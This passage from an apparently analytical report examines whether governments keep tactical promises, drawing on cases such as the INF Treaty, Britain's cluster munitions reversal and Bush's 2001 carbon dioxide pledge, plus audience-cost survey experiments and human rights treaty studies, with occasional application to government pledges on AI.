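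Washington now had an offer close to the one it had made in 1981. Secretary of State George Shultz later wrote that reversing the American position after maintaining it through the years of protest "would be political dynamite". The two leaders signed the Intermediate-range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. The historian Stephan Kieninger writes that their governments had destroyed 2,692 missiles by June 1991, under inspections that went well beyond those of earlier agreements. The treaty expired in August 2019 after the United States withdrew, according to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019).

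Keeping the promise was politically difficult. The British and West German governments were hostile to the treaty, and a conservative group took out full-page advertisements calling it appeasement. Shultz told Reagan that all the real opposition in the Senate came from their own party.

#### How far the offer bound anyone

Explanations for the treaty differ. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Reagan’s Zero Option* gives the most familiar one, that the Soviets "folded" once the American missiles arrived. Wittner, a historian of the peace movement, credits the protesters, who put pressure on Congress, the allies and Gorbachev. Savranskaya and Blanton point to changes in Moscow, where military planners had known since the 1970s that an army could not advance across a radioactive battlefield, and Gorbachev thought the arms race was ruining the economy. According to a conference report by the German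 history network H-Soz-Kult, the historian Andreas Wirsching named the Soviet economic downturn, trust between the two leaders and the peace movement.

These accounts mostly explain why Gorbachev accepted the old offer. In judging whether it constrained anyone, the relevant people are those who would have preferred him to refuse. Reagan was not one of them, so the offer did not meaningfully constrain him. Shultz's remark about dynamite is the most direct evidence that Washington could not have refused, but he wanted the treaty and was writing after it had become a success. Thatcher would have preferred a refusal but had to accept the result. However, Wittner finds that American pressure overcame her objections, and it is hard to say how much harder she would have resisted if she had not praised the idea in 1981.

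The offer probably affected the terms of the deal more than whether there was one. At Reykjavik the Americans agreed to let Moscow keep some missiles in Asia. Perle called this "a foolish mistake" and says that they later got back to zero everywhere, but had to accept weaker verification in exchange. The old position gave them something to return to. Granieri notes in *It's Only Easy in Retrospect* that few people predicted the result. As with the Helsinki promises, much depended on Gorbachev's coming to power.

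### Britain and cluster munitions

A cluster munition scatters dozens or hundreds of small bombs, some of which fail to explode on landing and later kill civilians. British forces used cluster munitions in Kosovo in 1999 and Iraq in 2003, and the government regarded them as lawful and useful. By late 2006 campaigners and several governments, led by Norway, wanted a ban. British ministers began to distinguish "dumb" cluster munitions from "smart" ones, which would destroy themselves if they failed to go off.

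In Oslo in February 2007, Britain and 45 other states promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008 prohibiting cluster munitions that "cause unacceptable harm to civilians". The wording allowed Britain to argue that its newer weapons caused acceptable harm. The next month it withdrew two older types from service but kept an artillery shell and a helicopter rocket. Britain appeared to be giving up what it could spare to protect the rest. Margarita Petrova's *Rhetorical Entrapment and Normative Enticement* (2016), the main scholarly study of the case, describes Britain at this stage as a spoiler.

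It is less clear that the whole government was insincere. In a letter that leaked in November 2006, Hilary Benn, the international development secretary, urged his colleagues to give up "dumb" cluster munitions, while the Ministry of Defence wanted to keep what it had. The government's position was a compromise between people who disagreed, and each may have meant their part of it.

British ministers had argued that reliable cluster weapons were acceptable, which gave critics a standard they could test. Israel had fired shells with self-destructing bomblets into southern Lebanon in 2006. Norwegian People's Aid and other researchers examined what was left on the ground and, in a report published in late 2007, estimated that roughly one bomblet in ten had failed. Manufacturers and armies had been claiming about one in a hundred. Given their earlier argument, ministers could not easily call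 the failure rate irrelevant. Campaigners pressed the point in Parliament and the newspapers, and several retired British commanders joined them.

On 28 May 2008, near the end of the negotiations in Dublin, the prime minister, Gordon Brown, announced that Britain would support a ban that covered the weapons it still had in service. The conference adopted the treaty two days later. Britain ratified it in 2010 and finished destroying its stockpile in 2013.

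Petrova attributes the change to two pressures. One is entrapment, in which Britain's humanitarian arguments left it without a respectable defence of its remaining weapons. The other is "normative enticement", meaning the credit a government hopes to get for leading on a popular cause. The two are difficult to separate because Brown was unpopular in the spring of 2008 and had reasons to want a moral success whatever his ministers had said before. Giving way also became easier because the treaty lets its members fight alongside countries that still use cluster munitions, which removed much of the danger to military cooperation with the United States.

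Still, this case meets the test for constraint better than the zero option does. The Ministry of Defence had a documented preference for keeping the weapons, but identifiable people held the government to its own criterion, and it gave the weapons up. The commitment also held in July 2023, when the Biden administration announced that it would send cluster munitions to Ukraine. Völkerrechtsblog's *Dissecting the Debate on Cluster Munitions* (2023) notes that states' criticism was sometimes indirect, and that neither the United States nor Ukraine belongs to the convention, which 111 countries had ratified. The British prime minister by then, Rishi Sunak, was a Conservative who strongly supported arming Ukraine. When questioned, he pointed out that Britain had signed a convention that discouraged the use of these weapons, though he did not try very hard to stop the Americans.

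### The disarmament plan of 1955

In the early 1950s the United States, Britain and France proposed ceilings on the armed forces of the great powers, with the United States, the Soviet Union and China each keeping between 1 million and 1.5 million men. By spring 1955 the Western governments had combined such ceilings with a staged prohibition of nuclear weapons at United Nations subcommittee talks in London. The Soviet Union had long preferred to call for banning nuclear weapons first.

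On 10 May 1955 the Soviet delegation accepted the Western force ceilings and much of the Western timetable. It also proposed international inspectors at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields. The French delegate thought the offer looked too good to be true. The American delegate said he was gratified to see Western ideas accepted to such an extent.

The United States did not accept the offer. The talks adjourned within days, and at a summit in Geneva on 21 July Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies" instead, under which the two powers would exchange plans of their military installations and photograph each other's territory from the air. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American research organisation CNA, uses Open Skies as its example of nuclear cooperation that failed. On 6 September the American representative, Harold Stassen, told the subcommittee that the United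 States was placing a reservation on all the positions it had taken before the Geneva summit.

The evidence of insincerity comes from the American archives. Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, finds that the two sides were close to agreement on the main terms by May, and that declassified documents suggest the United States did not want an agreement. He concludes that this was not a prisoner's dilemma, the game in which both players would gain by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. If one government prefers no deal to a deal, the other can't win it over with concessions, which only take away reasons it can give for refusing.

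That doesn't quite show that Washington had been insincere all along. Eisenhower had appointed Stassen in March 1955 to review disarmament policy, so the American delegates in London may have been defending an inherited position while the government was reviewing it. There was also a serious technical objection to the Soviet plan. The Soviets conceded in their own paper that inspectors could not be sure of finding hidden nuclear weapons, and a country that hid a few dozen hydrogen bombs while its rival disarmed would have had an enormous advantage. The plan also called for closing military bases abroad, which would have hurt the United States far more than the Soviet Union.

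The Soviet government and Western disarmament campaigners invoked the old position. Philip Noel-Baker, a British Labour politician who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1959, used the episode as central evidence in his book *The Arms Race* (1958). Washington therefore had to explain itself, and it suffered some lasting embarrassment among people who followed the subject. Larger consequences are hard to identify. Britain and France had helped to write the plan but did not break with the United States over it. In December 1955 the UN General Assembly asked governments to give priority to Open Skies, Eisenhower's substitute, and to a Soviet proposal for ground inspectors. The substitute had therefore largely served its purpose, since a government that replaces an old promise with an attractive new one can claim to have made progress.

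### Carbon dioxide in 2001

In a speech on energy in Michigan on 29 September 2000, five weeks before the election, George W. Bush promised to require power stations to reduce their emissions of four pollutants, including carbon dioxide. This went further than the plan of his opponent, Al Gore, who relied on incentives for the same plants. The main reason to think the promise was tactical is that it let Bush, a Texan with close ties to the oil industry, take a stronger position than a famous environmentalist.

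Bush's first head of the Environmental Protection Agency, Christine Todd Whitman, believed the promise was sincere. She repeated it on television in February 2001 and again in early March at a meeting of environment ministers in Trieste. In a memorandum of 6 March, she told Bush that global warming was a credibility issue for the United States abroad. On the same day, four Republican senators asked him to clarify his position. Coal producers and electricity companies were also lobbying hard against the promise.

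Bush replied to the senators on 13 March that he did not believe the government should make power plants cut their carbon dioxide emissions, and that carbon dioxide was not a "pollutant" under the Clean Air Act. He cited California's power shortages and a new Energy Department analysis of how a cap would affect electricity prices. White House officials said that including carbon dioxide in the campaign promise had been a mistake.

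If that was true, Bush may have been more careless than insincere. He may have read out a list his staff had written and learned only later what one word on it committed him to. Whitman evidently believed that he meant it. The record doesn't show whether he was careless or insincere, and voters would have seen no difference.

The reversal weakened Whitman, who had given her word to foreign ministers ten days before. She never recovered much authority in the administration and left in 2003. The reversal also angered European governments, which became angrier at the end of March when the administration said it had no interest in the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty that Clinton's government had signed. Bush then commissioned a report from the National Academy of Sciences, gave a speech on climate change in June and announced a voluntary target the following February. He might have done less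 if he had never mentioned carbon dioxide. In Congress, Senator James Jeffords left the Republican Party in May 2001, more over education spending than over the reversal, and took over the environment committee. He got a bill covering all four pollutants through the committee in 2002, but the full Senate never voted on it.

Bush had to justify dropping the promise, but he did not have to reverse his decision, and voters re-elected him in 2004. He could drop it because he did not need the support of the people who most wanted it kept, who were mostly not his voters. His party's control of Congress and dependence on coal states could also explain the outcome, without rhetoric playing any part.

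### The disarmament steps of 2000

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges its members to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith, and they meet every five years to review it. In May 2000 they agreed on thirteen "practical steps". In one, the five recognised nuclear powers gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals eventually. Other steps were more specific, such as bringing the nuclear test ban treaty into force and preserving the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences.

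The Clinton administration had tactical reasons to agree. The US Senate had rejected the test ban seven months earlier, and a group of seven non-nuclear states, including Egypt, Ireland and South Africa, was demanding evidence that the nuclear powers took disarmament seriously. A failed conference would have looked like an American failure. But the administration was not insincere about every step. Clinton had signed the test ban and wanted the Senate to approve it. There is much less sign that his government, or any of the other four, expected to give up its last weapons.

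The administration that took office in January 2001 wanted neither the test ban nor the limits on missile defence. It withdrew from the missile defence treaty in 2002 and told other members that year that it no longer supported some of the thirteen steps. At the next full review, in New York in May 2005, the non-nuclear states quoted the 2000 text and asked the United States to reaffirm it, but it declined. Members even disputed whether the agenda should refer to the 2000 outcome, and the four-week conference went more than a week without an agenda. It ended without any agreement on substance.

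American officials responded that the conference should concentrate on the countries that broke the rules. North Korea had announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003, and Iran had concealed nuclear work for years. The officials also pointed to large cuts in the US arsenal, including those agreed with Russia in 2002.

The refusal hurt the United States, though it didn't hurt any official personally. The United States had come to New York wanting tighter controls on nuclear fuel technology and consequences for states that left the treaty, and it got neither. The dispute over the thirteen steps doesn't fully explain this, since Egypt and Iran were obstructive for reasons of their own, and the conference might have failed anyway. The other nuclear powers were also content to let the Americans take the criticism.

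In 2010, under Barack Obama, the United States joined a consensus that reaffirmed the practical steps of 2000, which it had discarded by 2005. The earlier commitments were still available to a government that found them useful, much as the Helsinki promises were to Gorbachev. But Obama already favoured a world without nuclear weapons, and there is no sign that the old text led him to do anything he did not already want to do.

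### Comparing the five

| Case | Specific demand? | Counterpart able to say yes? | Allies staked on it? | Change of government in between? | Ready excuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero option (held) | Yes, no missiles on either side | Yes, and it did in 1987 | Yes, they had defended it to angry voters | No | Weak, since Moscow dropped its condition on SDI |
| Cluster munitions (held) | Loose in 2007, definite by 2008 | Yes, a treaty conference with a deadline | Partly, Norway and other organisers | New prime minister, same party | Weak after the evidence from Lebanon |
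| Plan of 1955 (dropped) | Yes, numerical ceilings | Yes, and it largely did | Partly, Britain and France | No | Strong, hidden nuclear weapons |
| Carbon dioxide (dropped) | Fairly, but with no figure or date | No | No, apart from Whitman's assurances | No, but a candidate became president | Strong, power shortages and prices |
| Steps of 2000 (dropped) | Some steps were, others were not | Not in a single exchange | Many non-nuclear states | Yes, and another before 2010 | Strong, North Korea and Iran |

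The obvious difference between the position that bound Washington in 1987 and the one it dropped in 1955 is that in 1987 the president wanted the deal. Having a counterpart able to accept doesn't separate the positions that bound from those that were dropped, because Moscow accepted both times. Its acceptance put pressure on Washington in 1987, but in 1955 it only made the Americans admit sooner that they wanted something else. The specificity of the demand doesn't separate the two groups either, since the 1955 plan was the most detailed of the five.

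A change of government seems to have mattered in only one case, although a campaign promise may count as something similar. Whether allies were involved fits the cases somewhat better. Western European leaders had taken a great political risk by accepting American missiles, partly by telling their voters that the United States was willing to remove them. Even those who privately disliked the American offer had a reason to mind if the United States went back on it. Nobody who mattered to Bush in 2001 had taken a comparable risk.

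A ready excuse is the factor that best matches the outcomes, but also the one most distorted by hindsight. Reagan's government could have said in 1987 that Soviet superiority in tanks and troops made removing the missiles too dangerous, and several European officials believed that. This excuse looks weak now partly because Reagan didn't use it, just as the excuses of 1955 and 2001 look strong partly because they worked. Avoiding circular reasoning would require judging an excuse by what people said before the government made its decision. The British case comes closest to meeting that standard, because the findings from Lebanon appeared some months before Brown gave way.

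Governments kept their tactical promises in two of these five cases, but five chosen cases cannot show how often this happens in general. The selection effect that Fearon described for military threats applies here too, because these are cases that scholars or journalists noticed. All five governments were also democracies with a free press. Estimating how often governments keep such promises would require a full list of statements, compiled before anyone knew how they had turned out.

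## Survey experiments and cross-national statistics on broken promises

Famous cases cannot show what usually happens when a government breaks a promise, because historians choose which cases to study and governments choose which promises to make. In survey experiments, researchers avoid both problems by describing an invented leader and randomly varying whether he keeps his word. Cross-national statistics cover most countries, which avoids the first problem but not the second. The experiments suggest that people dislike leaders who go back on their word, but mind less if the leader had promised restraint, and hardly at all if he has a good excuse. The statistics suggest that a treaty can change a government's conduct even if the government signed it for show, but mainly in countries where citizens have some freedom to press for compliance.

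### Broken threats

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, ran the first experiments of this kind, on about 1,100 American adults. They read a short invented scenario in which one country invades its neighbour. In one version, the president says that the United States will stay out, and it does. In another, he threatens to send troops if the invasion continues, but when it continues he does nothing. People who read about the empty threat were 16 percentage points more likely to disapprove of the president. No Americans fight in either of these versions, so Tomz attributed the difference to the empty threat.

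This is direct evidence of an audience cost, the political penalty a leader faces for going back on a public commitment. The penalty was larger when the president had escalated further before backing down. Tomz found it throughout the population, but especially among politically active people, who have the most influence on policy.

A real president might still not carry out the threat. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, pointed out that Tomz had not compared the approval a president loses by backing down with the approval lost by going to war. They ran two experiments on representative samples to measure presidential approval after every outcome, including war. A president who would lose 16 points by backing down but 25 by fighting (the second number is invented) does better to back down. Similarly, a government might lose some support by building an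 AI system it had promised not to build, but lose more by keeping the promise if voters thought it was letting a rival get ahead.

### Broken promises of restraint

The president in Tomz's vignette broke his promise by doing nothing, but a government that promises to hold back on AI would break its promise by acting. Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) ran the experiment closest to this situation in *Backing Out or Backing In*. They noticed that 72 percent of those who explained their disapproval to Tomz complained that the president had said one thing and done another. If that was their real objection, people should also punish a president who promises to stay out of a war and then enters it.

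Levy and colleagues recruited 2,226 Americans in the summer of 2014 through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The sample was younger, more male and better educated than the US population, but the results looked similar when they analysed such groups separately. They used Tomz's scenario but added versions in which the president breaks a promise to stay out, which they call "backing in". Between 365 and 378 people read each version.

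| What the president said | What he did | Share who approved |
|---|---|---|
| The US will stay out | Stayed out | 51% |
| The US will stay out | Sent troops | 41% |
| The US will stay out | Sent troops, citing new information | 51% |
| The US will send troops if the attack continues | Sent troops | 53% |
| The US will send troops if the attack continues | Did nothing | 29% |
| The US will send troops if the attack continues | Did nothing, citing new information | 65% |

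To isolate the effect of inconsistency, Levy and colleagues compared presidents who took the same final action. Presidents who stayed out of the war lost 22 points if they had threatened to fight, and those who sent troops lost 12 points (confidence interval 4 to 19) if they had promised not to.

They suggest two reasons why people were more forgiving of the broken promise. Readers were somewhat more likely to assume that the president had learned something new when he entered a war than when he abandoned a threat. The threat also named the event that would trigger it, while the promise named no conditions, so readers may have taken it to mean that the country would stay out for now. If so, the wording of AI pledges would matter a good deal. A pledge that humans will "always" keep control can't be read as applying only for now, although it leaves plenty of room to argue about what counts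 as control.

Respondents did not think a president who entered a war after promising to stay out was much less competent, but they were over 30 percentage points more likely to think that other countries would doubt American promises in future. This suggests that other countries might penalize a president for breaking such a promise more than voters would, but only if respondents were right about how other countries would react, which the experiment could not test.

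Even the 12-point penalty may not be reliable. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs* (2022), a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, repeated the experiment in July and August 2021. It again found a penalty for backing out of a threat, but none for entering a war after promising to stay out. The preprint suggests that such penalties may depend on the period or context. One failed replication doesn't refute the original, but the evidence that people punish leaders for breaking promises of restraint now consists of one result for and one against. The evidence on empty threats is much more consistent.

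### Excuses

In *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz were the first to test the effect of giving the president an excuse for backing down. Their vignette again involved an American threat against an invader. Without an excuse, backing down raised disapproval by about 22 points. When the president said that new information had shown intervention was not in the national interest, 39 percent approved of him, compared with 33 percent for a president who had stayed out from the start. The six-point difference was not statistically significant, so it is safest to conclude only that the excuse removed the penalty.

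In the experiment by Levy and colleagues, a president who dropped a threat, citing new information, had approval 14 points higher than one who had never made the threat. When a president broke a promise to stay out of a conflict, the same excuse reduced the penalty from 12 points to a statistically insignificant 2.

Another comparison in the table is closer to the choice a leader faces once he has spoken. If he has promised to stay out, he gets 51 percent approval for keeping the promise, 41 percent for breaking it without explanation, and 51 percent for breaking it with one. On these figures, the promise restrains a president only if he has no explanation to offer for breaking it. After a threat, he gets more approval for backing down with an explanation (65 percent) than for carrying it out (53 percent). These comparisons mix people's views about consistency with their views about the war,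 but a real leader would have to take both into account.

The experiment probably makes excuses look more effective than they are. Respondents read that the president had received the intelligence and that military experts agreed with his decision. A real president would face opponents who said he had invented the intelligence and experts who disagreed. In a follow-up, Levy and colleagues tested the intelligence and the experts' agreement separately. Each reduced the penalty, the intelligence slightly more.

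*Is There a Trump Effect*, a 2019 experiment by Miles Evers, Aleksandr Fisher and Steven Schaaf, found that the punishment for backing down was not partisan, although polarisation might have made people readier to excuse presidents from their own party. It also found that appealing to the national interest again reduced the punishment.

A government that wants to drop a promise about AI will usually have new information to cite as an excuse. Models improve within months, and outsiders cannot easily check intelligence about a rival's progress. However, an accident would also be new information, and the excuse would be harder to use just after one.

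### Inconsistency or the policy itself

Tomz's result has another possible explanation. The president who makes an empty threat has both threatened war and broken his word, while the president who stays out has done neither. *Promises or Policies* (Chaudoin 2012) uses the example of a hawk and a dove. The hawk may disapprove of the president because he wanted the United States to fight, and the dove because she dislikes threats. The survey would count both as punishing the president for breaking his word, even if neither cares about consistency.

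Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, designed an experiment to separate these motives. They distinguish an inconsistency cost, for saying one thing and doing another, from a "belligerence cost", for threatening force in the first place. They concluded that earlier experiments may have overestimated how much people care about inconsistency, and that the balance between the two costs depends on a leader's supporters, since hawks mind inconsistency more and doves mind belligerence more. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs* (2019) criticizes the earlier vignettes on similar grounds and questions whether concern for the nation's reputation explains the punishment at all.

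A promise of restraint on AI is not belligerent, so the public would not punish a government for belligerence when it made one. If some of the 16 points in Tomz's experiment came from people who dislike threats, the penalty for breaking a promise of restraint should be smaller than the penalty for backing down from a threat, as Levy and colleagues found.

Chaudoin also tested broken agreements directly, using trade. He recruited about 3,500 Americans through Mechanical Turk in 2012, and *International Organization* published the study in 2014. Respondents read about an invented American maker of metal brackets, Arena Inc., which was losing business to a European competitor. They all read that the president had imposed import restrictions that would protect the company's workers. One group also read that the restrictions broke free trade agreements and that Europe would sue at the World Trade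 Organization. Among the other groups, some read that construction workers would lose their jobs, some read a vague objection with no content, and some read no objection.

The president's approval was 68.8 percent among people who read no objection and 58.0 percent among those who read about the broken agreements, a drop of 10.8 points. Chaudoin then divided respondents by their answers to a later survey question on whether the government should encourage or discourage trade. Reading about the broken agreements affected only people with no opinion on trade. Protectionists already had reasons to support the restrictions, and supporters of free trade already opposed them, so it changed few minds in either group.

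Chaudoin ran a second survey to find out why people objected to breaking an agreement. The possibility of foreign retaliation and a dislike of breaking the law moved opinion more than inconsistency did. This fits an earlier experiment by Tomz, which Chaudoin describes, in which people were 17 percent more likely to oppose an embargo on Burma if they read that it would violate international law. Most statements about AI risk are not legally binding, so governments that drop them would avoid a large part of this disapproval.

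Chaudoin's findings offer some hope to people who want to hold governments to their word on AI. The people who reacted to the broken trade agreement were those without firm views, and probably few voters have firm views on how governments should report AI incidents. But it is difficult to get voters to notice a broken agreement. Only two-thirds of the people who had read about the trade agreement could pick it out of a list of four arguments at the end of the same survey.

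A Kenyan opinion poll shows how strong policy preferences can be. Kenya ratified the treaty of the International Criminal Court in 2005, and in 2011 the court began proceedings against six politicians over the violence that followed the 2007 election. Chaudoin cites a poll from January 2012 in which 82 percent of people in Nyanza, in the west, were happy that the court was pursuing the six, compared with only 44 percent in the Central region, where some of the accused were popular. Kenya's promise was the same in both regions, but they differed in other ways too, so the poll is weaker evidence than the experiment. However, it concerns a promise that a government really made.

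Bearce and Cook (2015) described the experimental results on audience costs up to then as "somewhat mixed", and the results are still at least as mixed after later studies.

### Chinese respondents

All of these experiments used American respondents. Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe ran two in China (*Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, 2019). One used a hypothetical crisis, and in the other they reminded respondents of recent events. In both, they asked how well the Chinese government was handling territorial and maritime disputes.

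Respondents disapproved more of inaction if the government had explicitly threatened to use force. Weeks had argued that officials can punish an autocrat for breaking his word, and this result suggests that ordinary citizens can disapprove too, although they have fewer ways to act on it. But respondents approved of vague threats that the government didn't carry out, which Weiss and Dafoe call bluster. A government can therefore gain support by making vague threats, without losing support when it does little. Approval also rose when the government justified present restraint by promising future success.

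Some Chinese respondents may have been unwilling to criticise their government in a survey. This would lower the disapproval recorded in every group. Weiss and Dafoe assigned the versions at random, so this reluctance should not create a difference between groups unless one version made people more cautious than another.

The results are harder to apply to AI because the respondents were judging whether Beijing had stood up to foreigners, and many of them presumably wanted it to. Citizens might instead be pleased to see the government break a promise to Washington to limit Chinese AI. The difference between explicit and vague words seems more likely to apply to AI, because it is easier to tell when someone has broken an explicit promise, whatever the subject.

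### What the vignettes leave out

A vignette experiment can show that breaking a commitment causes disapproval, because it randomly assigns respondents to different versions of a story. It shows this only for the moment, audience and kind of decision it tests.

Most vignettes involve threats to send troops. The backing-in experiment involves a promise of restraint, but the president breaks it by going to war. People may judge that quite differently from a decision to train a larger model or put an AI agent into a military system. War is also easy to understand and hard to hide, whereas a government might break a promise about AI in secret or in a way that only engineers would recognise.

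The president in most vignettes is an unnamed person with no record, and respondents learn about him and his promise in the same few minutes. Real leaders speak constantly and revise what they have said. *Trade Rage*, Don Casler and Richard Clark's study of economic threats, gives the example of a tariff increase that Trump postponed until March 2019 and then again with no fixed date. Someone who has followed a year of such announcements may no longer take them seriously, and so may not punish the leader for dropping them.

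Respondents also read the promise only once, and no opposition politician or journalist repeats it to them. Repetition might increase the penalty, or people might get tired of hearing about it. The survey asks for their approval immediately, when no other issue competes for their attention. A voter who disapproves of a party's decision on AI in March may still vote for that party in November because of food prices.

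Tomz (2009), in *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs*, identifies three foundations: attitudes, expectations and institutions. Leaders have to expect that people will punish them, and people need some means of doing it. Vignettes mostly measure attitudes. They are least informative about rhetorical entrapment, where the pressure usually comes from other governments, legislators or campaigners, who may be able to impose costs even if the public never hears about the promise.

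None of the experiments described above tested a broken promise about AI. An experiment on this could vary how precise the promise was, who quoted it back to the government, and whether the government could say that a rival had broken its own promise first. Governments would probably use that excuse most, and it differs from citing new information because it blames someone else.

### The historians' challenge

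In survey experiments, an imaginary president makes the kind of threat that real presidents try to avoid. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), by Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard, examined historical crises and found that leaders rarely make threats that leave them no way out, because they consider it imprudent. The public cared more about the policy than about whether the leader had been consistent. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed using force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. People who worried about national honour wanted their government to stand firm whether or not it had threatened anything. The authoritarian governments receiving the threats did not seem to reason about audience costs in the way the theory requires.

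Trachtenberg's *Audience Costs* (2012), the study of great-power crises that Quek cites, reached a similar conclusion. Trachtenberg looked for evidence that a democratic government had deliberately made it hard to back down by committing itself in public, that its adversary had understood this, and that the commitment had affected the outcome.

Defenders of the theory reply that it predicts this, given the selection effect that Fearon and Schultz described. Tomz turned to experiments because of the same effect, since a researcher can present respondents with a hypothetical president who breaks his word.

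I think the reply succeeds only in part. It explains why leaders seldom incur audience costs, but Fearon also argued that leaders should want to create them because they make a threat believable. If leaders consistently avoid creating them, either they don't understand the advantage or they think the risk of being trapped outweighs it. Snyder and Borghard's evidence and Reiter's finding that alliance treaties leave room for escape both support the second explanation.

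On AI statements, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Both would expect a careful government to choose wording that lets it change course later. The historians conclude that such wording does little to constrain policy, while defenders of the theory can add that governments would not choose it so carefully if they could break clearer commitments without consequence. Wording is therefore some evidence of what governments fear. If officials fight to remove a date or a definition from a communiqué, they probably think someone could use it against them.

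### Treaties that repressive governments ratify

Human rights treaties provide a much larger set of promises that many governments had no intention of keeping. Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui's *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005) covers 153 countries from 1976 to 1999. It compares how far each government had committed itself to the main United Nations human rights treaties with yearly ratings of its abuses, such as killings, torture and political imprisonment.

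Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui found that governments that had ratified more human rights treaties were no less repressive, and in some analyses were more so. They call this the "paradox of empty promises". In their account, governments ratify to look respectable, and because nobody enforces the treaties, some use that image as cover while their conduct gets worse. But repression was lower in countries whose citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organisations. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui argue that the treaties helped make human rights a legitimate cause worldwide, which these organisations could then use to put pressure on governments.

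So the treaty seemed to make a difference only through the people who could invoke it. This fits the Helsinki case well, but the finding about those people has a weakness, because repressive governments prevent their citizens from joining foreign organisations. A government that is becoming less repressive will allow more of them to join, so the statistics would show a link between membership and less repression even if the organisations had no effect.

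#### Governments that choose to ratify

Comparing countries that ratified a treaty with countries that didn't is misleading because governments choose whether to ratify. A government that doesn't torture loses nothing by joining the convention against torture, so the comparison would credit the treaty with good conduct it didn't cause. A repressive government may ratify to quiet heavy criticism, which would make the treaty look harmful.

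Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui deal with this mainly by comparing countries that were alike in other respects, including wealth, democracy, involvement in war and past repression. This removes differences that the researchers can measure, but not differences in what governments privately intended, which are central to any question about insincere promises.

James Vreeland's *Political Institutions and Human Rights* (2008) shows how such a difference could arise. He found that dictatorships that allow several political parties torture more than other dictatorships and are more likely to join the convention against torture. When there is more than one party, some people dare to oppose the regime. The regime then has more opponents to torture, and those opponents also press it to sign treaties. Signing and torture could therefore be correlated even if the treaty had no effect on torture.

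The repression ratings may also be part of the problem. Christopher Fariss argued in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved over Time* (2014) that monitors had become stricter and found more abuses because they looked harder. A country that ratified several treaties between 1976 and 1999 could therefore have a worse rating at the end of that period even if its conduct had not changed. After correcting for this, he found that countries that had ratified the convention against torture treated people better than those that had not. This finding weakens the claim that empty promises make repression worse, though it doesn't prove that the treaty caused the better treatment.

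#### Simmons on the regimes in between

Beth Simmons begins *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) by asking why governments ratify treaties. Some ratify sincerely. Others share a treaty's aims but don't ratify, perhaps because their constitution makes it difficult. She calls a third group strategic ratifiers. They have no great wish to comply, but ratify because their neighbours are doing so and staying out would attract criticism. Their ratifications are close to what this report calls tactical statements.

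She argues that a treaty can change a government's conduct by putting an issue on its agenda, giving people grounds to sue and encouraging them to organise. Each of these depends on citizens having both a reason to use the treaty and some chance of succeeding. People in stable democracies mostly have the rights already, so they have little reason to use it, while those in stable dictatorships have a reason but are unlikely to succeed. She therefore expected the largest effects in countries between the two, such as those moving towards democracy, and broadly found this for several rights, including fair trials and freedom from torture.

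Simmons used instrumental variables to separate the effect of a treaty from the motives for joining it. These are factors that make a government more or less likely to ratify but have no other connection with its conduct. Her instruments included how difficult the country's ratification procedure is, whether its legal system comes from English common law, and how many countries in its region had already ratified. If countries with easy procedures ratify more often and later treat people better, the better treatment is attributed to the treaty, because the procedure itself is unlikely to have caused it.

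The method works only if the instruments affect governments' conduct solely through ratification. That is plausible for ratification procedures, but less so for the number of neighbours that have ratified, since a country surrounded by governments that are improving their conduct may improve for the same reasons. Yonatan Lupu tried another approach in *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment* (2013), estimating governments' preferences from the whole range of treaties they had joined. He found that the convention on discrimination against women improved women's rights, but found no significant effect for the convention against torture or the covenant on civil and political rights. Even studies that make serious attempts to deal with selection still reach different conclusions about which treaties work.

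An insincere ratification can have consequences after the government that made it loses power. Augusto Pinochet's military government in Chile ratified the convention against torture in 1988, shortly before the referendum that ended his rule. Partly because of that ratification, Britain's highest court decided in 1999 that he had no immunity from extradition for torture committed after the convention had come to bind Chile, Spain and Britain. The British government later sent him home on health grounds, so he never stood trial in Spain.

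### Where the evidence agrees and clashes

Findings from the experiments and case studies are most consistent on excuses. In the experiments, new information almost eliminated the penalty for breaking a promise of restraint. In the arms control and climate cases, whether a government kept its word was most closely related to whether it had a ready excuse. Opponents in the case studies could also take an excuse away, as researchers did in Lebanon by counting unexploded bomblets of the types Britain had defended. No vignette experiment has tested the effect of removing an excuse in this way.

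Chaudoin found that a broken agreement did not change the minds of people with strong opinions. This is compatible with the fact that Soviet dissidents and opponents of cluster munitions, who had very strong opinions, did more than anyone to hold governments to their word, because campaigners use an old promise to change other people's minds. His result does suggest that they should aim at people who are undecided.

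Helsinki mostly fits Simmons's finding about stable dictatorships, even though Soviet citizens used their government's promise with some success. The KGB had crushed the Moscow group by 1982, and the larger changes came only when Gorbachev was loosening the system. By then the Soviet Union was becoming the kind of regime in which she would expect a treaty to have an effect. Her statistics are less good at capturing the help that dissidents got from abroad while their own government was silencing them.

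The evidence conflicts more seriously over whether an insincere promise can do harm. The experiments hardly address this, and in most of the historical cases the promise at worst did nothing. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui suggest that making a promise may relieve the pressure to act. Fariss's correction makes this less convincing for human rights, but it remains plausible elsewhere. A government that has signed a declaration on AI risk can point to it when someone proposes a binding rule, and may then do less than if it had signed nothing.

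Treaties are also stronger promises than most government statements about AI. They are law, many have committees that review each country's record, and in some countries people can rely on them in court. If even treaties change governments' conduct only in some countries and for some rights, a sentence in a communiqué should change it less on average.

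## American and British statements on AI risk since 2023

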